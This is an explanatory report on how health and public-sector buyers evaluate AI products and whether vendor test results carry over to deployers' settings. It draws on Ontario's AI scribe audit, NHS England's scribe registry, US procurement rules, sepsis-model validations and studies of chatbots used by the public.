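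Two recordings can show that a product makes serious errors, but they are far too few to estimate how often. The results may also overstate the products' accuracy. A language model can produce a different note each time it processes the same recording, so a vendor could have generated ten notes, submitted the best one and truthfully signed that it was unedited. The auditor found no evidence that any vendor did this, but noted that the process would not have prevented vendors from doing it or from altering the notes.

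Supply Ontario therefore had evidence of errors before it approved any products, and its evaluators deducted points for those errors. But the average vendor lost only 8 points for accuracy, or 1.5% of the total.

A better rule would have been hard to choose on the spot. All 20 products made at least one of the three kinds of error, so a rule that allowed no errors would have excluded every product. A rule against recording the wrong drug would have left 8 products, some of which may have avoided that error only by chance in those two conversations. A buyer who wants a useful minimum has to decide beforehand which errors should disqualify a product, then test it on enough cases to find them.

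### Taking the vendor's word

Supply Ontario checked security and bias less than accuracy. Of the 20 approved vendors, 11 submitted no outside security audit or certificate, and 5 submitted no assessment of security threats or privacy risks, though all declared that they had the necessary documents. Supply Ontario tells buyers that it required vendors to provide at least one recognised security certification. The auditor's account differs because the competition's rules allowed vendors to give a date by which they would supply their documents.

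Vendors had to describe their processes for dealing with bias but didn't have to send any test results. A scribe that mistranscribes people with certain accents could therefore have met this requirement with a well-written description. Supply Ontario also accepted the vendors' word that they stored and processed patients' data in Canada.

In Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run*, doctors who use scribes argue that this reliance on unverified claims was the auditor's most important finding, although news coverage focused on hallucinations. They have a point, because a doctor who reads a note carefully might notice an invented blood test but cannot tell where the vendor keeps the recording.

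The auditor found the same habit elsewhere in the Ontario government. The ministry in charge of digital services had bought a facial recognition system to verify people's identities. One of the vendor's own test reports described its sample of 214 people as "too small" and insufficiently diverse, yet the ministry did not challenge the report.

### How Ontario replied

The auditor made five sets of recommendations about scribes, all of them to Supply Ontario.

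| Recommendation | Supply Ontario's reply |
|---|---|
| Give security, privacy, bias and accuracy more weight in future AI purchases | Disagrees, and considers the combined weight of the mandatory and scored criteria appropriate |
| Set minimum scores for those criteria | Agrees, and will include minimum thresholds |
| Review other jurisdictions' standards for scribes and adopt the best practices | Agrees, and will review guidelines from Ontario's privacy commissioner |
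| Have vendors build in a step where users confirm that they have reviewed the note | Agrees, and will work out with vendors whether this is feasible |
| Get outside security reports every year and with every software bid, and check what they cover | Agrees, has put annual reports into current scribe contracts, and will consider requiring them with bids where feasible |
| Ask for evidence of bias testing, or test for bias itself | Agrees, and will require results from vendors |
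| Require live demonstrations | Agrees, and will consider using them |

Supply Ontario's one disagreement is easier to defend than it looks, because mandatory requirements set minimums. An agency with many of them can reasonably give the same subjects less weight in the scoring. However, vendors met these requirements by declaring that they did.

Some of the agreements commit Supply Ontario to very little. For instance, the auditor asked it to require live demonstrations, and it agreed only to consider them. It made a firmer promise to set minimum thresholds, but it said these were to make sure that "security and privacy controls are emphasized" and did not mention accuracy. The next competition could therefore set a minimum score for security without setting one for the accuracy of the notes.

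Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, disputed the auditor's conclusions. According to CHCH's *Ontario auditor general finds problems with medical AI transcription tool*, he said the errors occurred only in a testing phase, not in use with doctors, who would always review the notes. He added that doctors already using scribes were saving an average of five to seven hours a week. He also said that doctors make any final decision about prescribing (CP24, 2026).

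Crawford was right that the errors came from simulated recordings, and the auditor did not measure how often scribes make errors in real consultations. But Supply Ontario had approved the products that made those errors, and clinics had been able to buy them for a year. Shelley Spence, the Auditor General, replied that her own doctor had used a scribe at a recent appointment and that she had asked the doctor to check the transcript. OntarioMD's guidelines tell doctors to review the notes, but the scribes did not have to make doctors confirm that they had.

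Spence's office will check on progress after two years and again after five, by which time the current list will have expired unless Supply Ontario extends it. The list has grown to 29 vendors.

Canada Health Infoway, which promotes digital health nationally, has since tried a stricter approach. It offered up to 10,000 primary care clinicians a funded one-year licence for a scribe from a vendor it had vetted, according to the C.D. Howe Institute's *Scaling Up* (2026). The programme drew on Ontario's work, but its advisory group took part in vendor testing and live demonstrations. In an independent evaluation, about 90% of clinicians rated the tool as valuable and roughly three-quarters reported saving time. These results are good reasons to want a scribe but poor evidence of accuracy, because a doctor can also save time by failing to notice that a detail is missing.

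A careful comparison of products protects patients only if their clinicians use the approved one. Ontario's public servants had one approved chat tool, Microsoft Copilot Chat, but it accounted for only 6% of their use of generative AI websites between April and August 2025. In 2024, before the list of scribes existed, an unapproved transcription tool at an Ontario hospital recorded a meeting about patients and automatically sent the notes to current and former staff.

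### England's registry

NHS England also keeps a national list of AI scribes, but it doesn't score them. NHS England's *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry* (2025), a public notice, invited vendors to apply by sending in:

- a price list, and a form explaining how the product connects to patient record systems
- a recorded demonstration of each capability, up to three minutes long
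- a document covering the model's accuracy, limits and bias
- material that explains the product to buyers
- evidence of benefit in the NHS, such as case studies
- a completed Digital Technology Assessment Criteria form, the NHS's standard assessment for digital products, with its certificates
- proof of registration as a medical device and of safety monitoring after sale
- a signed declaration about the product's capabilities and performance

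The 2025 notice called for device registration from every vendor. NHS England updated its guidance on scribes on 29 July 2026, and *Ambient scribing in the NHS*, an article by the law firm Bird & Bird, describes device registration as a condition of joining the registry only where such registration applies.

An NHS purchasing team checks that each application is complete and gives the vendor feedback on its videos. The notice doesn't mention a common accuracy test or a pass mark. Vendors record the videos themselves and can presumably re-record them as often as they like.

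NHS England is open about how little a listing on its registry of AI scribe suppliers proves. *Adopting ambient scribing products in health and care settings* states that NHS England does not endorse any of the suppliers and carries out only "preliminary completion checks". The *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* tells buyers that their local NHS organisation is responsible for all assurance and decision-making. But other NHS material could give a hurried buyer a different impression. NHS England's guidance on scribes calls the registry an "accepted list of suppliers". The press release for the registry's launch in January 2026, *NHS backs AI notetaking to free up more face-to-face care* (2026), says the technology uses AI to "accurately generate" transcriptions and summaries. The registry listed 19 suppliers at its launch and 30 by October.

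Local buyers can ask to see any supplier's evidence, so each hospital doesn't have to collect the same certificates. They still have to compare the products, test them, run the purchase and negotiate the contract. The accuracy documents may not help much with the comparison, because two vendors can measure accuracy on different conversations and count errors differently. A large hospital can compare the products by running its own test, but a family doctor's practice with a part-time manager probably can't.

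Ontario's auditor cited England as an example of how to reduce errors in AI notes, but Ontario's central agency did more to check accuracy than England's registry team does. It required every vendor to process the same two recordings and had medical professionals mark the results, so a buyer with access to those marks could at least compare products. NHS England plans to publish guidance on evaluation and monitoring, along with example safety cases, during 2026 and 2027. It is also working on a national offer of "assured, standardised services", which could spare local buyers some of this work.

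### What to put in the contract

A buyer's test before purchase is weak evidence about the product a year later if the vendor can change it freely or refuse further testing. The White House budget office gave US federal agencies instructions on this in Vought's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a memo usually called M-25-22 and issued together with M-25-21. The memo applies to contracts that agencies put out to bid from 30 September 2025, and to renewals after that date. It exempts common commercial products in which AI plays a minor part, such as a word processor that suggests spellings, but it probably does apply if people would use the word processor mainly for its AI.

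Agencies must test vendors' products as far as practicable before they choose one. They should also seek demonstrations in conditions close to real use. If an agency expects a high-impact use, it must tell vendors what documents they will have to provide so that it can complete the impact assessment that M-25-21 requires.

The contract must then let the agency keep evaluating the system, for instance every three or six months, and the vendor must give it the access and time to do so. When the agency runs an independent evaluation, it must use data it has defined itself. That data should resemble what the system handles in practice, and the vendor should not be able to see it, because it could then adjust its product to pass the test. Ontario gave its two recordings to the vendors, so it did not have this protection.

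The memo also lets an agency leave the testing to the vendor where that is most appropriate. The agency must then watch the testing closely and ask for results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce, if practicable. The contract must describe the vendor's test procedures and can't prohibit the agency from sharing the results internally.

None of this specifies how accurate a product should be. The memo strongly encourages agencies to define the results they want and write them into the contract, so a hospital could tie part of the fee to the share of notes that list a wrong drug. But each agency has to choose its own measures. Lee, Huffman and colleagues (2025) point out in *OMB issues first Trump 2.0-era requirements for federal agency AI procurement, use* that the previous administration's memo called on agencies to adapt the risk management framework of the National Institute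 of Standards and Technology, the federal standards body, and that the new memo doesn't mention it. This gives agencies more flexibility, but two that buy the same product may find it harder to compare their results.

The memo is weakest on changes to the product. It only encourages agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards before release, or that the vendor restore the old version if the new one falls short. Agencies "should consider" asking for advance notice of new AI features or components. This may be the most important clause for a product built on a general model. If a vendor replaced the underlying model in January and the agency's next evaluation was in June, staff would rely for five months on a model that nobody at the agency had tested. Without a notice clause, they might not know it had changed.

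## Do a vendor's test results hold in the deployer's own setting?

A vendor's accuracy figure describes how one version of a product performed on one set of test cases. The deployer will use the product on other cases, often with different instructions and sometimes with a newer underlying model. The deployer can correct for some of these differences by reweighting, which means averaging the vendor's results for each kind of case, weighted by how often the deployer sees that kind. For other differences, it has to run a new test.

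| What differs | Example | Does reweighting help? |
|---|---|---|
| Case mix | The vendor tested mostly routine cases, but the hospital sees mostly complex ones | Often, if the vendor reports each kind of case separately |
| Language | Callers switch between English and Punjabi | Only if the vendor tested such callers separately |
| Record format | The test used typed notes, but the hospital keeps old letters as scans | No, unless the vendor also tested scans |
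| Missing information | A blood result isn't back when the system makes its prediction | Only if the vendor tested incomplete cases separately |
| Several turns of conversation | The test used one complete question, but real users add details bit by bit | No |
| Instructions | The deployer tells the model to keep answers short | No |
| Model version | The vendor has replaced the model since the test | No |

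### Reweighting for case mix

Suppose a product is 95% accurate on routine cases and 60% accurate on complex ones. If 90% of the vendor's test cases were routine, the product scored

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5%.

At a specialist hospital where only 40% of cases are routine, the same product would score

0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 60% = 74%.

Both figures are correct. A hospital could have worked out the 74% before buying from the vendor's separate results, but not from the 91.5% alone.

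The corrected figure is also less certain than the original. If the vendor used 500 test cases, only 50 were complex, so the true accuracy on complex cases could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 74%. This uncertainty has little effect on the vendor's average, because only a tenth of the vendor's cases are complex. More than half of the hospital's cases are complex, so its average could be anywhere from about 66% to 82%.

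The same arithmetic applies when a test mixes tasks. *CardioBench* (Li, Bian and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on 13 tasks, using records from a heart department in Shanghai. The models averaged 86 out of 100 for organising test reports into a summary and 17 for reading electrocardiograms, the traces of the heart's electrical activity. The best model averaged about 63 across all the tasks, which is of little use to a clinic that wants only the summaries.

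Reweighting assumes that the product is equally accurate on a given kind of case in both places. A "complex case" at the vendor's test site has to be about as hard as one at the hospital, with similar information in the record. This assumption failed badly for one widely used hospital product.

### The Epic sepsis models

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better when doctors treat it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American maker of electronic health records, released a model that calculates a sepsis risk score from a patient's record. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model is much simpler than a language model, but few products have had as much outside testing.

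Most of these tests report the AUROC, the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations and got 0.63 (recounted in Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026, *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*). At the alert setting examined in the Michigan test, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis and raised alerts in 18% of all hospitalisations.

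One reason for the gap was that Epic and the researchers counted different patients as having sepsis. Epic had used billing codes, which the researchers considered too imprecise to matter to patients, though one of them said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong (University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). A later study of nine hospitals found that patient mix also mattered, with the model doing worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once (University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*).

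The model could also pick up on what doctors already suspected. Doctors order antibiotics and blood cultures when they think a patient may have sepsis, so a model that uses those orders as inputs can predict sepsis without detecting anything the doctors have missed. Yang and colleagues cite a test in which the first Epic model scored 0.62 on all predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. When the researchers removed predictions made after the first sign that doctors were planning treatment, it scored 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. Reweighting by age or illness would not have revealed this. The orders that produced the higher score are missing at a hospital where doctors order tests later, or where nobody has yet suspected sepsis.

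In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which each hospital can adjust using its own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. All four had first adjusted the model to their own patients.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
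|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score at which the model catches 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that score | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version scored higher at every site than the old one, which scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients. The independent researchers' results were close to Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86, and scores at two sites were higher than Epic had reported.

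The cutoff, however, didn't carry over. Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases with Emory's cutoff score of 37, and using Michigan's cutoff of 14 at Emory would have given staff there many more alerts to deal with.

Reweighting Emory's results would also have misled Michigan. At the chosen cutoff score, the model had a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 94% at Emory. Applying those figures to Michigan's sepsis rate of 4.1% gives a positive predictive value of about 30%, meaning that nearly one flagged patient in three would have sepsis. The actual proportion was about one in eight. The calculation corrects for how common sepsis is, but patients with and without sepsis were also harder to tell apart at Michigan.

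Wong and colleagues suggest several reasons. The model seems better at finding infections that patients arrive with than those they develop in hospital, and Michigan and Oregon treat sicker patients who stay longer. Missing information also contributed. Epic advises against relying on the model's scores in the first hour if a patient's blood count isn't back, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis within that hour and had no count. This removed 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory from the results in the table.

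The choice of sepsis definition still matters with the new version. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent trial of it on 198,494 visits to hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system in Massachusetts. The same scores gave an AUROC of 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions the researchers used. Under the definition that gave 0.89 overall, the model scored 0.92 for patients whom the emergency department sent home and 0.75 for those it admitted. The 0.75 is more relevant to a hospital that wants alerts for its wards, but most of the visits in the study were by patients who went home.

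Results do sometimes transfer well. Duke University's sepsis model, Sepsis Watch, scored between 0.906 and 0.960 at four sites in a community health system, as Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*. But a hospital couldn't have known whether its product would perform like Duke's model or like Epic's first one. An Epic spokesperson told the health technology reporter Anuja Vaidya that the company already advises its customers to validate such tools locally and customise them.

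General models might perform more consistently across settings than sepsis predictors, because their developers train them on far more varied material than a few hospitals' records. But they also pose a new difficulty, because a chatbot's answer depends on what somebody types, whereas a sepsis model reads the record automatically.

### When people ask the questions

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised experiment with 1,298 people in the United Kingdom. Participants read a description of someone falling ill at home, decided what kind of care to seek, and named the conditions they thought relevant. Some had help from one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they normally would, mostly search engines and the NHS website.

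When the researchers gave the models the full description of each case, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right kind of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right kind of care in less than 44.2%. The control group chose care about as well as the people using the models and was better at naming conditions.

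In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out some of the information the model needed. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds of all conversations, but many participants didn't include it in their final answer. Part of this gap may come from the scoring, because the models mentioned an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation and participants listed only 1.3, which gave the models more chances to be right. But only about a third of the models' suggestions were correct, and participants were barely better than chance at identifying them.

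Small differences in wording could greatly change the model's advice. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The usual tests would not have predicted these results. Bean and colleagues scored the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored over 80% while fewer than 20% of the people using it succeeded. They also replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients did better than real people and varied much less, and their results on naming conditions were unrelated to the human results. So a vendor that has tested its product on thousands of simulated conversations may still not know how well it works with real callers.

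The three models date from 2024 and current ones are far more capable, so today's products are unlikely to produce the same 34.5%. A better model may ask for missing details or state its advice more clearly. The researchers thought newer models would do better on medical benchmarks but weren't sure that users would get better results, which a deployer can find out only by testing with people.

### Which assumptions fail?

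Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, used data from this experiment to estimate where the accuracy went. They started with the models' 95% on complete descriptions written by doctors and relaxed one assumption at a time:

1. With single messages written by participants, accuracy fell to 83%, a loss of 12 points.
2. With conversations of several turns, it fell to 64%, a loss of another 19 points.
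3. With the participant rather than the model giving the final answer, it fell to 34%, a loss of another 30 points.

The first two losses come from what the authors call *task assumptions*, which are assumptions that the test conversations resemble the real ones. A deployer can check these by collecting real conversations and grading the answers. The last loss comes from an *outcome assumption*, that people will act on a correct answer. Someone has to observe what people do next to check that, because even realistic test questions can't show it.

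The split is approximate. Relaxing the assumptions in a different order could change the size of each part, and the figures come from a single experiment. The split is still useful to a deployer because the two kinds of loss need different remedies. The vendor can make the product ask for important details that callers leave out, but a more accurate model won't help much if callers get the right answer and ignore it.

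The drop in performance when participants used their own wording fits an argument in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026). Most benchmarks supply cases that an expert has already organised, but real patients arrive with a jumble of symptoms and worries. Doctors sort these out by taking a history, so a benchmark that starts with the finished history leaves out a large part of diagnosis. In a classic study of 80 new outpatients, doctors' diagnoses from the referral letter and history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases.

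Raman and colleagues propose that whoever designs a benchmark should publish a *BenchmarkCard* with it. The card answers a few factual questions:

- What use is the benchmark meant for?
- Who wrote the examples?
- Does each example contain all the information needed?
- Do the examples have one turn or several?
- Does the test treat the model's output as the final decision?
- What outcome does it measure?

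The deployer then writes next to each answer whether the same is true of its own service. For example, a debt helpline's vendor may have tested the product on complete questions written by advisers. Most of the assumptions may hold if the helpline's advisers will type the questions, but several fail if callers will type them. The helpline then knows which assumptions to test first.

The paper acknowledges that nobody has yet shown that these cards improve deployers' decisions. It also responds to the objection that such testing costs too much by saying that checking task assumptions takes only a few samples from the service. That is true for detecting large drops in performance. If a vendor reports 95%, a deployer needs roughly 40 graded conversations to have a good chance of detecting a drop to 83%, but about 200 to detect a drop to 90%, which is a lot of work for a small charity.

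### A test can also make a model look worse

Failures in a test don't always carry over either. A study in *Nature Medicine* reported that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health chatbot, recommended care that wasn't urgent enough in 51.6% of emergencies. In the test, the chatbot had to choose one of four letters and could not ask questions. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) investigated how much these rules affected the results. It used other general models because ChatGPT Health wasn't available in Australia, where the researchers work.

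In one asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in 0 of 25 attempts when it had to choose a lettered answer and in all 25 when it could answer in its own words. GPT-5.2's count rose from 4 to 25. Two Claude models got all 25 right in both formats.

In the researchers' second experiment, by contrast, accuracy was slightly lower in free conversation. They ran the original study's 60 reference cases through six models, which were 81.8% accurate in the original format and 78.7% accurate when they answered patient-style messages freely. On the four clear emergencies, the models appeared to recommend too little urgency 17% of the time in the original format and 50% of the time in free text. But every free-text answer counted as a failure on these emergencies told the patient to get care the same day. The graders had to record that advice as "within 24–48 hours" instead of "emergency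 department now". Many of these answers also told the patient to go straight to hospital if certain signs appeared.

A vendor's test may use a format that the deployer's users will never see. The format can raise or lower the product's score, and the effect can differ between models, so a deployer shouldn't assume that the vendor's results overstate the product's performance. It makes sense to test the product in the form people will use, and to have someone read the answers that the scoring marks as wrong.

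### Tests built closer to use

Some researchers now build tests from the material a service handles. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) used the notes of 68 patients at Stanford Health Care in California, who had a median of 400 notes each. A language model wrote questions that a doctor might ask when admitting each patient and answered them from earlier notes. After physicians checked them, 508 questions remained.

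The researchers tested nine models with five ways of finding the relevant notes. The answers included between 28% and 78% of the facts in the reference answers. Invented facts were rare, and in a sample 99.2% of the facts in the models' answers matched the record. A vendor could truthfully advertise almost no hallucinations for a system that leaves out a quarter of what a doctor needs to know. The figures probably overstate omissions somewhat, because doctors disagree about which facts belong in an answer and the main test compared each response with only one reference answer.

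The results depend on how the product finds notes as well as on the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite found 43% of the facts when it read the patient's most recent notes, and 18 percentage points more when a search step picked out relevant passages from the whole record. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 8 points lower when it ran its own searches than when it read recent notes. A vendor's figure therefore doesn't apply if the hospital installs a different arrangement from the one the vendor tested.

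A hospital that can't rely on the scores could still use the method to generate questions from its own notes and test a model on its own record format. The researchers generated a second set of questions from admissions two years later, without further help from clinicians, and it was about as difficult as the first. The hospital's clinicians should still check a sample of the questions, because the physicians who validated the generator used Stanford's records.

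The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, has built a test for public services from more than 22,000 computer-generated questions of the kind citizens ask, with answers from GOV.UK. The models tested were generally accurate, but some of their answers were badly wrong. One model said a pregnant woman could get the Sure Start Maternity Grant in Scotland, where it isn't available. Another said that adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate always requires a court order.

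The ODI's findings on instructions are more useful to a deployer than a ranking of the models. The models became less accurate when the researchers told them to be more concise, and also when the researchers gave them example answers to imitate. Both are ordinary ways to adapt a product to phone screens or a house style, and neither looks like it could affect safety.

These results don't measure the accuracy of GOV.UK Chat, because that product searches government guidance before it answers. The questions are also synthetic, so they may be tidier than what people really type. But the ODI is releasing its code and data, so an agency could test its own product, with its own instructions, on the same questions and then add some that people have sent it.

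### What users' ratings can show

Once a product is in use, the deployer can also collect feedback from its staff. Unell, Fuentes and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Centered Evaluation*, studied an assistant built into an academic hospital's records system, where clinicians could rate each answer thumbs up or down. They trained a simple statistical model to predict, before the assistant answered, whether the clinician would reject the answer.

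The predictions were moderately good, with an AUROC of 0.719. They were clearly better when the researchers included the clinician's job, the department and the language model in use, rather than the question alone. What counts as a good answer seems to vary between departments in the same hospital, so a rating from another hospital's clinicians is weak evidence about one's own hospital.

Ratings are also a poor measure of accuracy. Clinicians rated only 1,196 of 74,729 interactions, or 1.6%. Trainee doctors used the assistant often but rarely rated it, while nurses rated it more often. A clinician may reject a correct answer because it is too long, or approve a wrong one without noticing the error.

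Members of the public are even less likely to notice. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated three chatbots' answers to patients' questions. The physicians' ratings differed clearly between the chatbots, but the laypeople rated all three favourably. With so few raters the result is only suggestive, but a vendor's customer satisfaction score shouldn't count for much as evidence of safety.

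### New versions and old evidence

A new version of a model can behave differently even when its headline score barely changes. *PSEBench* (2026) tests whether language models can sort reports of patient safety incidents according to a written policy. GPT-5 scored 97.0 for reaching the right verdict and GPT-5.5 scored 97.8, but their scores for passing ambiguous cases to a human were 7.8 and 66.5. This change was an improvement, but it would still have surprised a hospital that had planned its staffing around GPT-5. A later version could get worse at passing on ambiguous cases, with an equally small change in the headline score.

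Deployers who distrust vendors might turn to published research, but it usually covers older models. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) analysed 11,628 papers on language models in healthcare. The newest model in a paper was on average about four months old at publication in early 2023, and about 18 months old by mid-2026. Among randomised trials that named a model, 62% had tested a model family that its developer no longer updated, and half didn't specify the version.

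The paper attributes the lag more to researchers' choice of models than to the time that trials take. Trials of model families still in development were no further behind than other kinds of study, though there were only 22 such trials. Because of the lag, a deployer often has to choose between independent evidence about an old model and the vendor's evidence about the current one.

### What vendors can test better

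The vendor's evidence is still useful, especially on rare failures, which take many test cases to rule out. If a system passes a test of *n* cases with no serious failures, the tester can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. At that confidence level, a charity that checks 300 conversations and finds no serious failures can rule out a rate above 1%. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 conversations. A large developer can run that many overnight, but if it grades them automatically, the result is only as reliable as the grading.

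Developers can also pay specialists to spend weeks trying to make a model produce dangerous instructions, leak private data or ignore its restrictions. This is part of the "upstream" work that McDermid, Jia and Habli assign to developers. A housing charity lacks the staff and expertise to repeat this testing and would gain little from trying.

A vendor with many customers can also see patterns that no single customer could. By August 2025, Epic's newer sepsis model was in use at 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals between them. Michigan could learn from its own data that a score of 14 suited it, but discovering that the right score varied so widely required comparing sites. Deployers should ask vendors for each site's results, including the worst, as well as the average.

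A deployer can rely more on the failures a vendor reports than on the successes. If a vendor reports that its AI scribe sometimes swaps drugs with similar names, a hospital should assume that this will happen there too until its own tests suggest otherwise. If the vendor reports that it never saw a swap, the hospital needs to check whether the test covered its specialties, the accents of its staff and patients, and the drugs it prescribes. Good results from misuse testing need checking too, because a deployer that changes the model's instructions or removes a filter may undo a protection that those results depended on.

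### What to reuse and what to measure

A deployer can use a vendor's results to reject products and draw up a shortlist. It can reuse the vendor's misuse testing if it keeps the same model version and safeguards. If the vendor breaks down results by type of case, the deployer can reweight them to match its own mix of cases, as long as it has some reason to think that cases of each type are similar in both settings. It can also borrow test questions and scoring methods, which saves a small organisation much of the work.

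The deployer has to measure what the vendor's tests don't cover, starting with whether the product gets the right information. For a hospital, this means running the product on its own records and checking how often patients' test results are missing or late. For an advice charity, it means using past enquiries as people wrote them, including the confused ones, because if an adviser tidied them up first, the results would partly reflect the adviser's work.

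The deployer also has to find its own cutoff for any system that flags cases, and count how many alerts its staff would get at that cutoff. Four hospital systems using the same sepsis model each needed a different cutoff score, even after adjusting the model to their own patients.

If the public will use the product, some members of the public have to try it before launch, and the deployer has to record what they decide to do as well as what the product tells them. Even a few dozen volunteers with made-up problems can show whether people leave out important details or misunderstand correct answers, though they can't show that the service is safe. The deployer should keep its test cases so that it can rerun them when the vendor changes the model and compare the new answers with the old ones by type of case and type of error, as well as by total score.

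## How have hospitals and agencies tested models, and what results did they accept?

Most American hospitals that use predictive AI say they test it on their own data. General models are newer, and the best evidence of how organisations test them before use comes from the few that have published detailed accounts. These organisations measured a lot before launch but seldom said in advance what result would have prevented it.

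### How common is local validation?

*New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools for accuracy* (McDill, 2025) describes a University of Minnesota study of 2,425 hospitals' 2023 answers to the American Hospital Association's yearly national survey. About 65% used predictive models, which estimate things like a patient's risk of sepsis or the chance that someone will miss an appointment. Of the hospitals that used them, 61% had tested the models for accuracy on their own data and 44% for bias.

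The federal brief *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) adds a second year of data and separates hospitals that tested most of their models from those that tested only some.

| Hospitals using predictive AI that checked for | At least some models, 2023 | All or most models, 2023 | At least some models, 2024 | All or most models, 2024 |
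|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 63% | 82% | 71% |
| Bias | 73% | 44% | 74% | 57% |
| Problems after launch | Not asked | Not asked | 79% | 58% |

The Minnesota figures of 61% and 44% are close to the "all or most" column for 2023, so they probably measure the same thing. Comparing them with the 82% and 74% for 2024 would wrongly suggest a large rise in the number of hospitals doing any testing. Instead, more hospitals tested most of their models rather than a few.

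These results are self-reported, and only about half of hospitals answered the American Hospital Association (AHA) survey in 2024. The AHA wants the person who knows most about a hospital's IT to fill it in, yet 15% of hospitals didn't know whether anyone had tested their models for accuracy, and 21% didn't know whether anyone had tested them for bias. A hospital can also answer yes if its hospital chain did the testing, perhaps on patients in another city. The survey has no question about what the hospital did when a model performed badly.

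Those figures leave out general models, which have spread quickly. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, found that 31.5% of hospitals had generative AI built into their records system in 2024. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that the share had risen to 61% a year later, or 77% counting tools outside the records system. AI scribes were the most common use, at 73% of hospitals, and 32% had a chatbot for patients.

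Hospitals that tested their predictive models most thoroughly were slower to adopt generative AI than some that tested less. Everson and colleagues compared hospitals that already used generative AI or planned to within a year. Those that checked most of their predictive models for accuracy and bias, and also monitored most of them after launch, were 12 percentage points less likely to have started using generative AI than those that did only one of the three. Hospitals that did none were also slower than those that did one. The researchers suggest that the thorough testers were waiting for better evidence, but a survey can't show that this was the reason.

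Small rural hospitals are a particular worry. Richwine and colleagues found that critical access hospitals, the smallest and most remote, were less likely than others to use predictive AI, after allowing for differences such as size and ownership. They found no clear difference in the use of generative AI. Some hospitals are therefore adopting general models without much practice at testing simpler ones.

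AHA (2025) included local testing of generative AI in its questionnaire, but Richwine and colleagues analysed only who uses the technology and for what. The answers about testing would be hard to interpret because AHA's example of accuracy for generative AI is "usefulness of generated text", whereas its examples for predictive models are sensitivity and specificity. A hospital whose doctors like their AI scribe could truthfully report that it had evaluated the scribe's accuracy, even if it had never compared the notes with recordings.

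### Stanford's ChatEHR

Stanford Health Care in California built a tool called ChatEHR that lets staff ask a general model about a patient's record. Its developers describe their tests in *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026).

Stanford's staff already had a secure chat tool, but they had to copy and paste text into it from patients' records. With ChatEHR, they open a tab in the record, choose the types of data and dates to include, and type a question. The system sends the selected data to a model, splitting it up if it is too long. According to Stanford HAI's *How To Build a Safe, Secure Medical AI Platform* (2025), early versions used a database that updated only once a night, so the team switched to live data.

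The model has instructions to answer only from the patient's notes and to say when the information isn't there. Stanford chose these instructions from three versions. The team ran each version on five questions about each of ten patients, and a physician scored the 150 answers.

Some of the system's tasks are fixed in advance, such as screening every patient on a ward for a transfer. For each of these tasks, the team builds a set of cases with answers that clinicians have agreed on, and reruns the set whenever the underlying model changes. In two early pilots in 2024, the system summarized new patients' histories in an ear, nose and throat clinic and drafted shift summaries for nurses. Two-thirds of the history summaries were usable, but only one in eight of the shift summaries was, and the team concluded that the instructions and data needed a lot more work. Shah and colleagues don't say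 what share would have been good enough.

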